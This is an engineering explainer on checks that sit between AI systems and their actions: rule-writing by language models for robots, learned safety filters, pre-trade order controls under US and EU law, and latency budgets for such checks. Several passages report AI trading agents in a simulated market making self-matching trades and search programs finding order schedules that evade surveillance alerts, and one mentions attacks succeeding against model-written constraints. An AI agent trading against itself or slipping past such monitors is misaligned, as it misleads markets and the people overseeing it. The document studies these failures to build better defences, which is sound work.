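Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules from ten general guidelines and a few examples. These rules stopped 95.6% of dangerous cases the model had not seen. But a rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle filled with wine, and a rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. A person could catch both errors by reading the rules before the robot uses them.

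### Slow checks that set limits for fast filters

A language model is too slow to approve every motor command, but most facts about a task's meaning change slowly. For example, a cup of water remains a cup of water while the robot carries it across the desk. The model can therefore determine which constraints apply, while a fast filter enforces the current ones at every control step without waiting for the model's next answer.

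Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a system for mobile robots. When a user gives an instruction such as "be quiet around the bed", a language model fills in a template with the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. If the instruction is too vague, the model can ask for clarification. GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

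A template can express less than temporal logic, but a person can read it quickly, and ordinary code can reject missing or absurd values. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar design for a robot that pours drinks. The robot's language model can only request actions in a fixed format, and separate software plans the motion and checks it for collisions.

Feng and colleagues' system then uses image segmentation to locate the bed and a predictive filter to test possible motions against the constraint. The filter takes 2 or 10 ms per step, depending on the version, and the robot's controller runs 20 times a second.

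In simulation, the robot reached its goal without violating a constraint in 92% of runs with instructions not to go under something, compared with 52% when its filter only prevented collisions. With instructions to slow down near certain objects, the rates were 90% and 10%. The robot did worst with vague warnings such as "fruits can fall from the trees", succeeding in 6 of 10 runs. In the other four, it violated no constraints but ran out of time, partly because the system marked too large an area as forbidden. The robot's route planner also received the forbidden areas, so the change of filter doesn't account for all of the improvement. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Feng and colleagues warn that missed objects and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position can put the constraint in the wrong place.

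Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, reduce the slow part's output to a single number. Twelve times a second, their system, AlphaAdj, sends a camera image to a vision-language model and asks how strongly the robot should yield to what is in front of it, from 0 to 1. To save time, it doesn't wait for the model to write out an answer. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the digits 0 to 9 as the next character and calculates the average. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the score is

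$$\frac{0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 6}{10} = 0.72$$

The score adjusts $\alpha$, the number that determines how fast a barrier function lets the robot approach an obstacle. An answer takes 0.158 seconds on average, during which the 60 Hz filter completes about nine steps with the previous score. The system keeps a score as long as the same obstacle affects the filter most, because the robot may turn its camera away from the obstacle while avoiding it.

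The robot left 0.405 m more room for a person than for a harmless object in the same place. AlphaAdj also caps $\alpha$ according to the distance to the obstacle and the robot's speed. If the model mistakes a person for a box, the robot may pass closer than it should, but the cap still applies.

The same principle would make the laptop rule safer. Until the slow check has identified the held object, the filter can treat it as a full cup and keep it away from everything that might be electronic. The robot then takes some detours at the start, but a late result from the check causes a delay instead of a spill.

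### One learned filter for many constraints

All the systems described so far translate words into a rule that ordinary software can test. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instead trained a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A learned function uses camera images and this text to estimate how safe the robot can remain if it carries out the proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the closest one that it rates as safe.

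In a simulated task of moving a block past objects with a robot arm, the filter cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but it also cut task success from 100% to 40%. The results were better in a task with three colored blocks, where the constraint named the block to grasp next. The unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block, but with the filter the robot grasped the blocks in the right order in 80% of episodes.

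The filter responded to the text constraint less reliably with unfamiliar objects. In tests where the controller deliberately drove the arm toward an object, the arm touched 26% of forbidden objects and 74% of permitted ones. With objects new to the filter, it touched 52% of forbidden objects and 60% of permitted ones, so naming an object in the constraint made little difference to whether the arm touched it.

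Tabbara and colleagues had hoped to use vision-language models to define what counts as a failure. They argue that a distance rule doesn't capture many household failures, because a robot can topple a bottle by pushing something else into it or spill a drink without touching anything nearby. They tested whether eleven models could recognize such failures, using 250 images of failures and 250 of harmless situations. For each image, the models had to decide whether an object named in the constraint had been touched, moved, tipped or spilled.

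| Model | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% |

Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, 75.8%, but missed almost half of the failures. Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B labeled every image harmless and still scored 50%. The researchers concluded that the models were not reliable enough and trained their filter with distance rules instead. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. However, the models only had to recognize failures that had already happened, while a checker has to predict them.

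### Whether to trust a learned judge

The case for a learned judge is that nobody can list every household hazard in advance. In a real kitchen, Brunke and colleagues' system stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. A programmer might anticipate these two dangerous pairings, but a home contains thousands, and people keep bringing in new objects.

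However, a learned judge makes mistakes, and its answers can vary between runs. Ravichandran and colleagues examined this variation by making their model's output more random. When the model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas, 4.3% of attacks succeeded, with or without the added randomness. Without this reasoning, 12.8% succeeded, and 25.7% with the added randomness.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is correct about 90% of the time. But a model that doesn't recognize hot wine as a hazard will probably get the question wrong all three times. A builder can instead save each constraint once a person has approved it, so that the controller always applies the same constraint to the same cup and laptop.

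The results also suggest that models identify hazards more reliably from text than from images. GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints when the objects were given as text, whereas the most accurate judge of images detected only 56.4% of failures. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but they support using a language model to propose constraints and ordinary code to enforce them. Well-known hazards, such as knives near children, should have fixed rules that the model can't remove.

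A model that watches the camera images can still be useful as an extra alarm. In the test of eleven models, Gemini raised an alarm about twelve times as often for a failure as for a harmless image, so an alarm is a good reason to stop and check again. At its false alarm rate of 4.8%, though, a robot that ran the check once a second would stop needlessly about three times a minute. The absence of an alarm should not count as permission to continue, because Gemini missed 44% of the failures.

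## Checking orders before they reach the market

A trading order is easier to check than a household task because it consists of exact values, such as a symbol, a quantity and a price. A checker can test most of them with simple arithmetic. US and European regulators have also long required a standard set of tests, which the checker's builder can use as a starting point.

### What the law requires

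Around 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any check, a practice called naked access. In the release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, the SEC (2010) calculated that a faulty program with such access could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. The calculation assumed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20.

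The rule ended naked access from July 2011. A broker with a direct connection to an exchange must now automatically reject orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition, or that the customer or broker isn't allowed to place. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may buy the software, but only from a company independent of the customer, and only the broker's own staff may adjust the financial limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the limits would be policing itself.

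The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. The rule also covers the quotes of market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. It doesn't cover futures, and it binds only the broker with the direct connection. A firm that sends all its orders through that broker has no duties under the rule.

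The EU's equivalent is *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, Article 15 of RTS 6, a regulation for firms that trade by algorithm. The article, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires price collars, maximum order values and sizes, and limits on the number of messages. Firms must also count how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the trading system must shut off until a designated employee turns it back on. Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists no known changes to the EU text since January 2018, and ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) still names the same five controls. A companion regulation, reproduced in the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, requires exchanges to apply their own price, value and size limits, but ESMA tells firms not to rely on those alone.

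ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order, such as its timing or quantity, even if a person has to authorize each order. A firm therefore can't avoid Article 15 by having an employee approve each order its AI agent proposes. In its briefing, which isn't binding, ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of signals from generative AI and other learned models when they design their controls, but it sets no separate limits for such signals.

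In the United States, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, warned in January 2026 that AI agents might act without human validation or beyond their authority. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that firms remain responsible for supervising agents even without new requirements for the technology. FINRA's chief information officer made the same point at a conference covered in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Jarvis's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (2026) reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in June to explain its view of agents at retail brokers. Rule 15c3-5 already covers agents' orders without a special clause, because it applies to every order that a broker sends to an exchange.

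But the rule's credit limits protect the broker, not the customer. A customer with $450,000 in cash can lose all of it on bad trades without costing the broker anything. Finder's *What happens to your money* compared the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five leave this risk with the customer. Anyone who gives an agent access to an account therefore needs tighter limits than the law requires of the broker.

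### Eight standard checks

The formulas below use $q$ for the quantity of the new order, $p$ for its limit price (the worst price at which it can trade) and $P$ for the current market price. The account holds $x$ shares, where $x$ is negative if it has sold borrowed shares, and has open orders to buy $B$ shares and sell $S$ shares.

| Check | The order passes if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | $p \leq (1+c)P$ for a buy, $p \geq (1-c)P$ for a sale | Market price |
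| Order size | $q \leq Q_{\max}$ | The order alone |
| Order value | $q \cdot p \cdot k \leq V_{\max}$, with $k$ shares per unit | The order and the contract's terms |
| Restricted list | The account may trade this product now | Permissions and trading halts |
| Worst-case position | $x + B + q \leq L$ for a buy, $x - S - q \geq -L$ for a sale | Holdings and open orders |
| Credit | $E + e \leq C$, with $E$ the account's exposure and $e$ the order's addition | Holdings, open orders and prices |
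| Duplicates | Fewer than $n$ matching orders in the last $\tau$ seconds | Recent orders |
| Message rate | Fewer than $M$ messages in the last $w$ seconds | A counter |

A price collar can catch errors that pass the size and value checks. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and two shares is a tiny order, so only a price check would catch the mistake. A market order has no price limit to test, but the checker can turn it into a limit order at the edge of the collar.

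The collar has to be wide enough for ordinary price swings, so a thinly traded stock needs a wider one than a heavily traded stock. The collar also moves with the latest trade. With a collar of 2%, a program could place ten buy orders in a row, each 1.5% above the latest trade, and push the price up by 16% without breaking the limit. Article 15 therefore requires collars over a period of time as well as for each order. A checker can do this by also comparing the order with the price a few minutes earlier.

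Size limits and value limits each catch orders that the other misses. A limit of 5,000 shares allows an order for $2.5 million of a stock that costs $500. A value limit of $100,000 allows an order for 200,000 shares at 50 cents, which may be more shares of that stock than trade in a day. Confusing units is also a common mistake. For example, an agent that wants options on 100 shares but orders 100 contracts gets options on 10,000 shares.

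The restricted list covers products that an account may not trade, such as options at a broker not qualified to deal in them. The SEC also expects brokers to check before each order whether trading in the stock has been halted, and to meet the rules on finding shares to borrow for a short sale. For an AI agent, a list of permitted products is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the model confuses two tickers, a short list of permitted products probably won't include the wrong one, so the checker will refuse the order.

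A duplicate check has to distinguish an order repeated on purpose from an accidental copy. An agent that gets no reply from its broker may send the same order again. If the software gives each intended order a unique number and keeps that number when it retries, the gateway can refuse any order whose number it has already received. This doesn't help when the agent loses its record of the first order and creates a new one, so the checker also has to compare orders by account, symbol, side, quantity and price. Brokers objected that this comparison would block customers who send identical orders on purpose, for instance to buy a large amount in small pieces. In response, the SEC let brokers set the parameters according to each customer's type and trading history.

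A message limit slows a runaway program but doesn't stop it. With a limit of ten orders a second, the faulty program in the SEC's example would still send 1,200 orders worth $7.2 million in two minutes. Article 15's limit on repetitions does stop it. With a limit of 50, the program can place at most $300,000 of orders before someone has to turn it back on. Changes and cancellations also count as messages, but the checker should let cancellations through even above the message limit.

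### Counting orders that haven't traded yet

Suppose an account may hold at most 10,000 shares of a company. It holds 6,000 and has open orders to buy another 3,000. An agent proposes to buy 2,000 more at $50.10, when the market price is $50. The price is close to the market, the size is ordinary, and the order is worth only $100,200, so it passes every check that looks at a single order. It even passes a check that adds it to the current holding, since $6{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 8{,}000$. The worst-case position, however, is

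$$x + B + q = 6{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

and the checker refuses the order. The largest purchase it could accept is 1,000 shares.

The checker has to total buy and sell orders separately, because open sell orders don't make room for the purchase. If the account also had orders open to sell 4,000 shares, the expected position might be lower, but a falling price can fill all the buy orders and none of the sell orders.

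The checker also has to add each accepted order to the total before testing the next. Otherwise, two orders for 1,000 shares that arrive together could both pass, and the worst-case position would again be 11,000. Article 15 requires firms to include every order in their totals immediately after sending it. The checker should subtract a cancelled order only after the exchange confirms the cancellation.

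Some firms wanted the SEC to count only completed trades. A market maker may have hundreds of open orders, few of which ever trade, so assuming that they all will greatly overstates what it is likely to hold. The SEC insisted on counting orders at entry because exposure can build up too quickly to wait for trades. However, it lets brokers discount the credit or capital exposure from open orders if a reasonable model supports the discount. If a similar model predicted that 30% of the open shares in the example would trade, the predicted position would be $6{,}000 + 0.3 \times 5{,}000 = 7{,}500$, and the order would pass.

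Counting open orders at less than their full value is risky because they don't fill independently. A sudden fall in price can fill every open buy order within seconds, just as the shares are losing value. The SEC expects a broker that uses a model to set this discount to monitor the model's accuracy, but a model that fails in a crash can look accurate during months of calm trading. An account run by an AI agent usually has few open orders, so counting them in full limits its trading only slightly.

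The credit check extends the calculation from one stock to the whole account. A broker can divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges, so that the check at each exchange counts only the orders sent there. In the SEC's example, a customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker can't move unused credit from one exchange to another, so a customer who trades at only one has to stop at $200,000. A central count would allow the full $1 million but would require every order to pass through one place.

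### Choosing the limits

Neither the US nor the EU rule sets amounts for the limits. For credit limits, the SEC's staff expects a broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to be able to show why it chose an amount and how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure. A limit so high that no order ever reaches it would not meet that last expectation. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among the faults its examiners have found.

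ESMA wants firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to take into account the strategy, the product, its price, trading volume and volatility, and the firm's risk tolerance. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the limits together. A firm can start from its own records. If a strategy's largest legitimate order in the past six months was for 1,800 shares, a limit of 2,500 leaves room for growth, while a limit of one million would stop almost no orders. The firm can then replay those six months of orders through the checker to count how many it would have refused.

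A new AI agent has no record of past orders on which to base limits, so its owner can work backward from the largest acceptable loss. An owner who can accept a loss of $500 in a day might allow $2,000 of purchases per day in large stocks, assuming the stocks won't fall by more than 25% before someone can react. The owner can raise the limits once there are enough orders to learn from.

ESMA also expects firms to record how often each limit stops an order. A limit that never stops one may be too loose, and if a limit stops orders every day, traders will look for ways around it. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks below the hard blocks that the law requires. Soft blocks warn traders earlier, and traders can dismiss them. ESMA suggests making the trader re-enter the order's details. This prompts a person to take a second look, but an AI agent can resend the details instantly, so a soft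 block on an agent's order should go to a person.

### The largest loss on an options order

Order value can be a poor measure of risk for options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, and whoever sold the put has to buy them at that price. A standard US contract covers 100 shares.

Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. It receives a net $1.00 per share, or $100. If the stock ends at price $s$ when both options expire, the profit in dollars is

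$$100 \times \big[\,1 - \max(100 - s,\, 0) + \max(95 - s,\, 0)\,\big]$$

Below $95, the bought put gains as much as the sold put loses, so the loss can't exceed $400. Suppose the agent leaves out the bought put and sells the other put for the same $1.00.

| Stock price at expiry | Profit with the 95 put | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 | $100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
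| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Both orders make money if the stock stays above $99, so they express the same view of the market, and a value check treats each as a $100 order. But the largest possible loss is almost 25 times as high without the bought put. (In a real market, the 100 put alone would bring in slightly more than the pair, which would reduce the $9,900 by the price of the 95 put.)

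A checker can find the largest loss without testing every price. Between strikes, the profit changes in a straight line, so its lowest value must be at a price of zero, at a strike, or above the highest strike. The checker calculates the profit at zero and at each strike. For prices above the highest strike, it counts the calls, which are options to buy shares. If the account has sold more calls than it has bought and owns too few shares to cover the difference, the possible loss is unlimited. Half of the systems in Wang and Saxena's audit would allow this.

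This calculation is valid only if all the options expire on the same day. If the 95 put expires a week before the 100 put, the account has no protection in the last week.

The checker also has to calculate the loss on each part, or leg, separately. If the agent sends the two puts as separate orders, the sale may go through without the purchase. The checker can use the $400 figure only if the exchange guarantees to fill both legs or neither. Otherwise it should require the agent to buy the 95 put first, or count the sale as a $9,900 risk.

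The same danger arises when the agent closes the position. Selling the 95 put raises the possible loss from $400 to about $9,900, even though the account owns the put and the sale brings in money. A checker that automatically accepts orders to close a position would allow this sale. It should instead calculate the most the whole account could lose if the order were filled.

### Small orders that add up

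A limit on each order also fails when the proposer splits a large order into small ones, as trading programs routinely do to avoid moving the price. ESMA requires firms to apply size and value limits to both the original order and each piece, and to check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original. The last check catches a program stuck in a loop that keeps sending pieces after the order is complete. ESMA also says that traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order.

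A limit on the worst-case position doesn't stop a program that keeps buying and selling the same 100 shares, because its holding never grows, but every round trip costs money. A daily cap on traded value would stop it. Neither limit is designed to prevent an account from displaying large orders that it plans to cancel, which traders call spoofing when the aim is to move the price by making demand look high.

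*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on single orders and on totals in a simulated market. A single account trades against background traders, who keep orders for 10 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices. The simulator fixes the random price moves and background trades in advance, so the researchers could run different checkers on the same market.

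All versions limited the worst-case position to 100 lots. The per-order version also rejected any order larger than about 20 lots, twice the normal quantity at the best price. It rejected orders that would give the account a third price on the same side, and orders that would trade with the account's own orders. The aggregate version added a cap of about 20 lots on total open orders on one side.

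The per-order checker rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price. In a scripted test, the account repeatedly placed these six orders, traded 2 lots on the opposite side and cancelled the rest. Over 40 simulated sessions, it gained an average of 22 tick-lots with or without the per-order checker, where a tick-lot is the smallest price step on one lot. The aggregate cap allows only two of the six orders, and with it the account lost an average of 26 tick-lots.

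A duplicate check might also catch six identical orders, but a program could easily vary their sizes.

The size of the cap's benefit follows from an assumption about prices. The simulator compared all open buys with all open sells and moved the price by two ticks when the imbalance exceeded 0.4. With 30 background lots on each side, 60 extra lots to buy create an imbalance of

$$\frac{90 - 30}{90 + 30} = 0.5$$

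while 20 extra lots create one of only $20/80 = 0.25$. When Nandi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.2, the cap no longer reduced the script's gain from the price moves at all.

### Two AI models as traders

Nandi and colleagues then let two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade in 1,680 sessions, 1,440 of them with Haiku. The model had either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the open orders in the market, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections. It then replied with new orders. In half of the sessions, the prompt also contained a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

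The surveillance rules checked for several patterns of spoofing and for self-matches, trades in which the account is both buyer and seller. A self-match changes nothing for the account but makes the market look busier than it is. Every alert in the study was for a self-match during market making, when a new order from the model matched one it had left open.

| Sonnet as market maker | Sessions with an alert | Lots both bought and sold |
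|---|---|---|
| No reminder, no checker | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| No reminder, aggregate checker | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Reminder, no checker | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Reminder, aggregate checker | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Without a checker, Haiku caused a self-match in only 3 of 240 sessions. The reminder didn't detectably lower that number, but it reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots per session. For Sonnet, the reminder reduced alerts without detectably reducing its trading, though two sessions still had an alert.

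The checker eliminated the alerts by rejecting any order that would trade against another order from the same account, so the zeros don't show that the model behaved better. Similarly, the alert for split orders requires open orders of at least three times the normal quantity. A cap of twice the normal quantity prevents that alert regardless of what the model does. A firm that wants to judge an agent's behavior should count the orders its checker rejected as well as the alerts.

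Across both prompts, the aggregate checker reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading, the lots it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejections, the cap on total orders caused only 9 and the ban on self-matches caused 16. The rule against offers at a third price caused another 63, because Sonnet often quoted at several prices. A checker with only the self-match rule would have prevented the same alerts, probably with a much smaller reduction in trading, but the study didn't test one.

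Some limits reduce legitimate trading much more than others. One optional rule blocked new orders when an account had cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 orders in the past half hour. Market makers cancel constantly to update their prices, and in one-hour sessions a scripted market maker's volume fell by 75% under the aggregate checker with this rule. When Nandi and colleagues instead halved the cap, so that it equalled the normal quantity at the best price, large market makers could hardly trade.

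The surveillance rules also missed schemes designed to avoid them. A search program tried different sizes, prices and timings for split orders and selected one schedule for each of 24 combinations of checker and price response. Over 100 new sessions each, 18 of the schedules gained on average from moving the price, and none of the 24 triggered an alert. When the price responded in proportion to the imbalance, the cap reduced the best schedule's gain by 38%, from 9.8 to 6.1 tick-lots. When only orders near the best price affected the price response, the cap reduced the gain by 16%.

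It isn't clear which assumption is closer to a real market. The researchers estimated the response from five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012, and these data don't show how prices react to one trader's orders. In a separate simulator, where trading among over a thousand programmed traders sets the price, displaying six times the normal quantity moved the price no more than displaying the normal quantity. If real markets work this way, traders gain less from large displays than the main simulator suggests, and a cap prevents less.

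The self-match results don't depend on this question, because the price response made no detectable difference to either model's alerts or trading as a market maker. However, they come from a simulated market with one product and no delays, and from two models by the same company. About 7% of Haiku's sessions and 8% of Sonnet's were incomplete because the model gave an unreadable reply. The study can't show how often AI agents trade with themselves in real markets, and a firm would have to test the study's experimental caps on its own orders.

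## Fitting the check into the time available

Nandi and colleagues ran their checkers in a market without delays. Real prices and real robots keep moving while a checker works, so a verdict can come too late to prevent harm or be out of date when the action takes effect. A builder can work out how much time the check may take in four steps:

1. Measure the loop's period, which is the time from one command to the next. At 20 commands a second, it is 50 ms.
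2. List every delay from the sensor reading to the effect, including network transfers, queues, the check itself and the time a brake needs to engage.
3. Add up the longest time each step can take, because averages hide the slow cases.
4. Decide what happens when the check isn't finished in time.

The control loop's period limits the time allowed between verdicts, and the total delay determines how old the data behind each verdict are. A checker that works on several commands at once can deliver a verdict every 50 ms even if each one takes 150 ms. It keeps up with the loop, but each verdict is based on the scene as it was 150 ms earlier.

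Published speed figures often leave out part of the delay. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot model that runs on a remote server, and its speed figures exclude communication with the robot. The paper puts the communication delay at 10 to 15 ms, which would take up 20 to 30% of a 50 ms period.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose an engineer times a filter that has to correct a robot's command every 50 ms. Each step starts when the previous one ends.

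| Step | Typical time | Longest time measured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 12 ms | 17 ms |
| Network | 4 ms | 15 ms |
| Locating the obstacle | 15 ms | 24 ms |
| Calculating the safe command | 4 ms | 11 ms |
| Sending it to the joint controller | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 36 ms | 70 ms |

The filter usually finishes with 14 ms to spare, but it can be 20 ms late. The five worst cases will rarely coincide, but steps that share a busy processor tend to slow down together, so the engineer should also time the whole path in a long test under heavy load.

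Even a system with consistent timing can have outliers. *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) reports 65,536 round trips between a small Linux computer and an interlock unit built on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The trips averaged 165 µs, with a standard deviation of 5 µs, but the slowest took 246 µs. A budget of 180 µs, three standard deviations above the average, would have been too short for that trip. The engineers had already reserved a processor core on the Linux computer and given the program real-time priority, so an ordinary installation would probably vary more.

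Queues cause much longer delays. At the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, an order normally takes about 12 µs to get from the network card to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. During one burst, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), the network card could take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond, but the engine could start matching only about 300. At 300 per millisecond, an order behind 100 others waits about a third of a millisecond, almost 30 times the normal delay.

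A count per second doesn't reveal such bursts. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025) reports a peak of 16,000 requests in one second for one derivatives product. That averages only 16 per millisecond, a small fraction of what the engine handled in the burst. Requests cluster because many traders react to the same event at almost the same moment. Bursts also delay an order checker. If it needs 50 µs per order and 100 orders arrive together, the last order waits 5 ms for its result, a delay that wouldn't appear in a speed test with one order at a time.

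### How long robot models take

Vision-language-action models usually need tens to hundreds of milliseconds per calculation, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That is too slow for one calculation per command, because *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) puts the control period at 33 ms or less for tasks with a lot of contact. Most models therefore output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from a single calculation. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions, and the robot carries out five before switching to a new chunk.

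The robot can keep moving while the model calculates the next chunk of actions. In *CT-VAM* (2026), each chunk supplies four actions, which last 200 ms at 20 Hz. The next chunk was always ready in time with a desktop graphics card, but with a small onboard computer the robot had to wait 0.6 ms per chunk. A 10 ms check after each calculation would lengthen that wait to 10.6 ms. With the desktop card, the same check might cause no wait.

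Running the calculation while the robot moves doesn't make the data fresher. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) describes a model that steers a medical endoscope and takes 70 ms to turn one image into 20 actions, theoretically enough for 285 actions a second. But the model processes only 14 new images a second, and that rate matters more for a checker that has to detect changes in the scene.

### How long order checks take

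The fastest traders have almost no time for a check. Deutsche Börse measures a trader's reaction time from when market data leave the exchange to when an order arrives. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 ns of this. For the most active products, about ten firms react in less than 2,830 ns, so their own systems take less than 43 ns.

Ordinary software can't do this, so such firms use FPGAs. In a 2024 test by the benchmarking organization STAC, an FPGA system needed at least 13.9 ns to receive data and send an order. The chip's maker, AMD, and the trading technology firm Exegy commissioned the test, according to AMD's sponsored interview *Ultra-low latency trading*. If a firm used this system and had 43 ns in total, it would have about 29 ns left for its trading decision and all its risk checks.

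A simple check fits into that time. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FinHardBench*, measured a delay of 3.9 ns on the critical path of a circuit that limits the message rate. They estimated that a complete trading system with a risk check would take 107.5 ns. For this estimate, they ignored queues and assumed a slower chip than trading firms use.

The slowest stage sets the clock speed for the whole system, so checks should avoid slow calculations such as division. In one circuit, a direct division lengthened the critical path from 5.3 to 307.7 ns. A price check can avoid division if software calculates the highest and lowest permitted prices whenever the market moves. The FPGA then makes only two comparisons per order. Changes to an FPGA's circuits can take weeks, so authorized staff should be able to load new limits without redesigning the circuits.

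Vendors' figures for risk checks often exclude the time an order spends in the rest of the gateway. A-Team Insight's *FPGA Momentum Accelerates!*, which dates from the early years of Rule 15c3-5, repeats the vendor Fixnetix's claim that its product ran more than 20 checks in less than 100 ns. The same product took at least 740 ns to pass an order from one network connection to the other.

Most firms don't compete at this speed. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026), by a company that licenses its software, reports that processing an order takes 0.41 µs of a round trip of about 18 µs through a cloud network. A check that took about as long would add about 2% to the round trip.

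A learned check can also be fast if the model is small. A reply to *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, cites a STAC-audited 99th-percentile latency of less than 2 µs for a small neural network on an FPGA. Up to 1% of checks could still take longer, which is up to ten a second at 1,000 orders a second.

| Component | Time | Type of figure |
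|---|---|---|
| FPGA rate limit | 3.9 ns | Circuit timing, Fu and colleagues |
| FPGA network input and output | 13.9 ns | Minimum in a commissioned test, STAC |
| FPGA trading system with a risk check | 107.5 ns | Estimate without queues, Fu and colleagues |
| Exchange's software gateway | 12 µs | Median, Deutsche Börse |
| Quadratic program in a safety filter | 0.4 to 11 ms | Research systems, Hu and colleagues, Park and colleagues |
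| Joint controller | Under 10 ms per cycle | Typical design value |
| Safety filter including image processing | 49 ms | Research system, Park and colleagues |
| Vision-language-action model | 70 to 190 ms per image | Averages for two models, *EndoVLA-OOV* |
| Vision-language model that gives a one-digit score | 158 ms | Average, Chen and Chandra |
| Large model that reasons in text | Seconds | Rough guide |

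The slowest entries take over a million times as long as the fastest, so a builder first has to find out which path a check will be on.

### What a slow stop costs in distance

For a robot that stops when a person comes near, delay translates directly into floor space. Part 2 of ISO's 2025 robot standard has a clause on minimum distances. A common way to calculate the protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to react, is

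$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C$$

The person walks toward the robot at speed $v_h$ during both the reaction time $T_r$ and the stopping time $T_s$. The robot moves at its full speed $v_r$ until the brakes engage and then travels the braking distance $B$. The allowance $C$ accounts for measurement errors and an arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The reaction takes 0.1 s and the stop 0.3 s, braking covers 0.15 m, and the allowances are 0.20 m. Then

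$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 \text{ m}$$

If a check delays the start of the stop by 0.2 s, the person and the robot keep approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s during that time. This adds 0.52 m to the required separation, bringing it to 1.61 m. The robot would then have to stop for people who are merely walking past, or the site would have to give up more floor space. A language model that needs two seconds would add 5.2 m. The slowest trip through the FPGA interlock, 246 µs, would add less than a millimetre.

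A slow check must therefore stay out of the path that triggers the protective stop. The laser scanner, the safety controller and the drive should be able to stop the robot without waiting for any other component. A slower check can still request a stop for reasons the scanner can't detect, or lower the robot's speed limit before anyone comes close. Lowering the limit helps only partly, because the person's speed stays the same. With the robot moving at 0.5 m/s, the two would still come 0.42 m closer during the additional 0.2 s.

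### The check-to-use gap

Even a check that meets its deadline relies on the state at one moment, while the action takes effect later. The time between that moment and the action's effect is the check-to-use gap.

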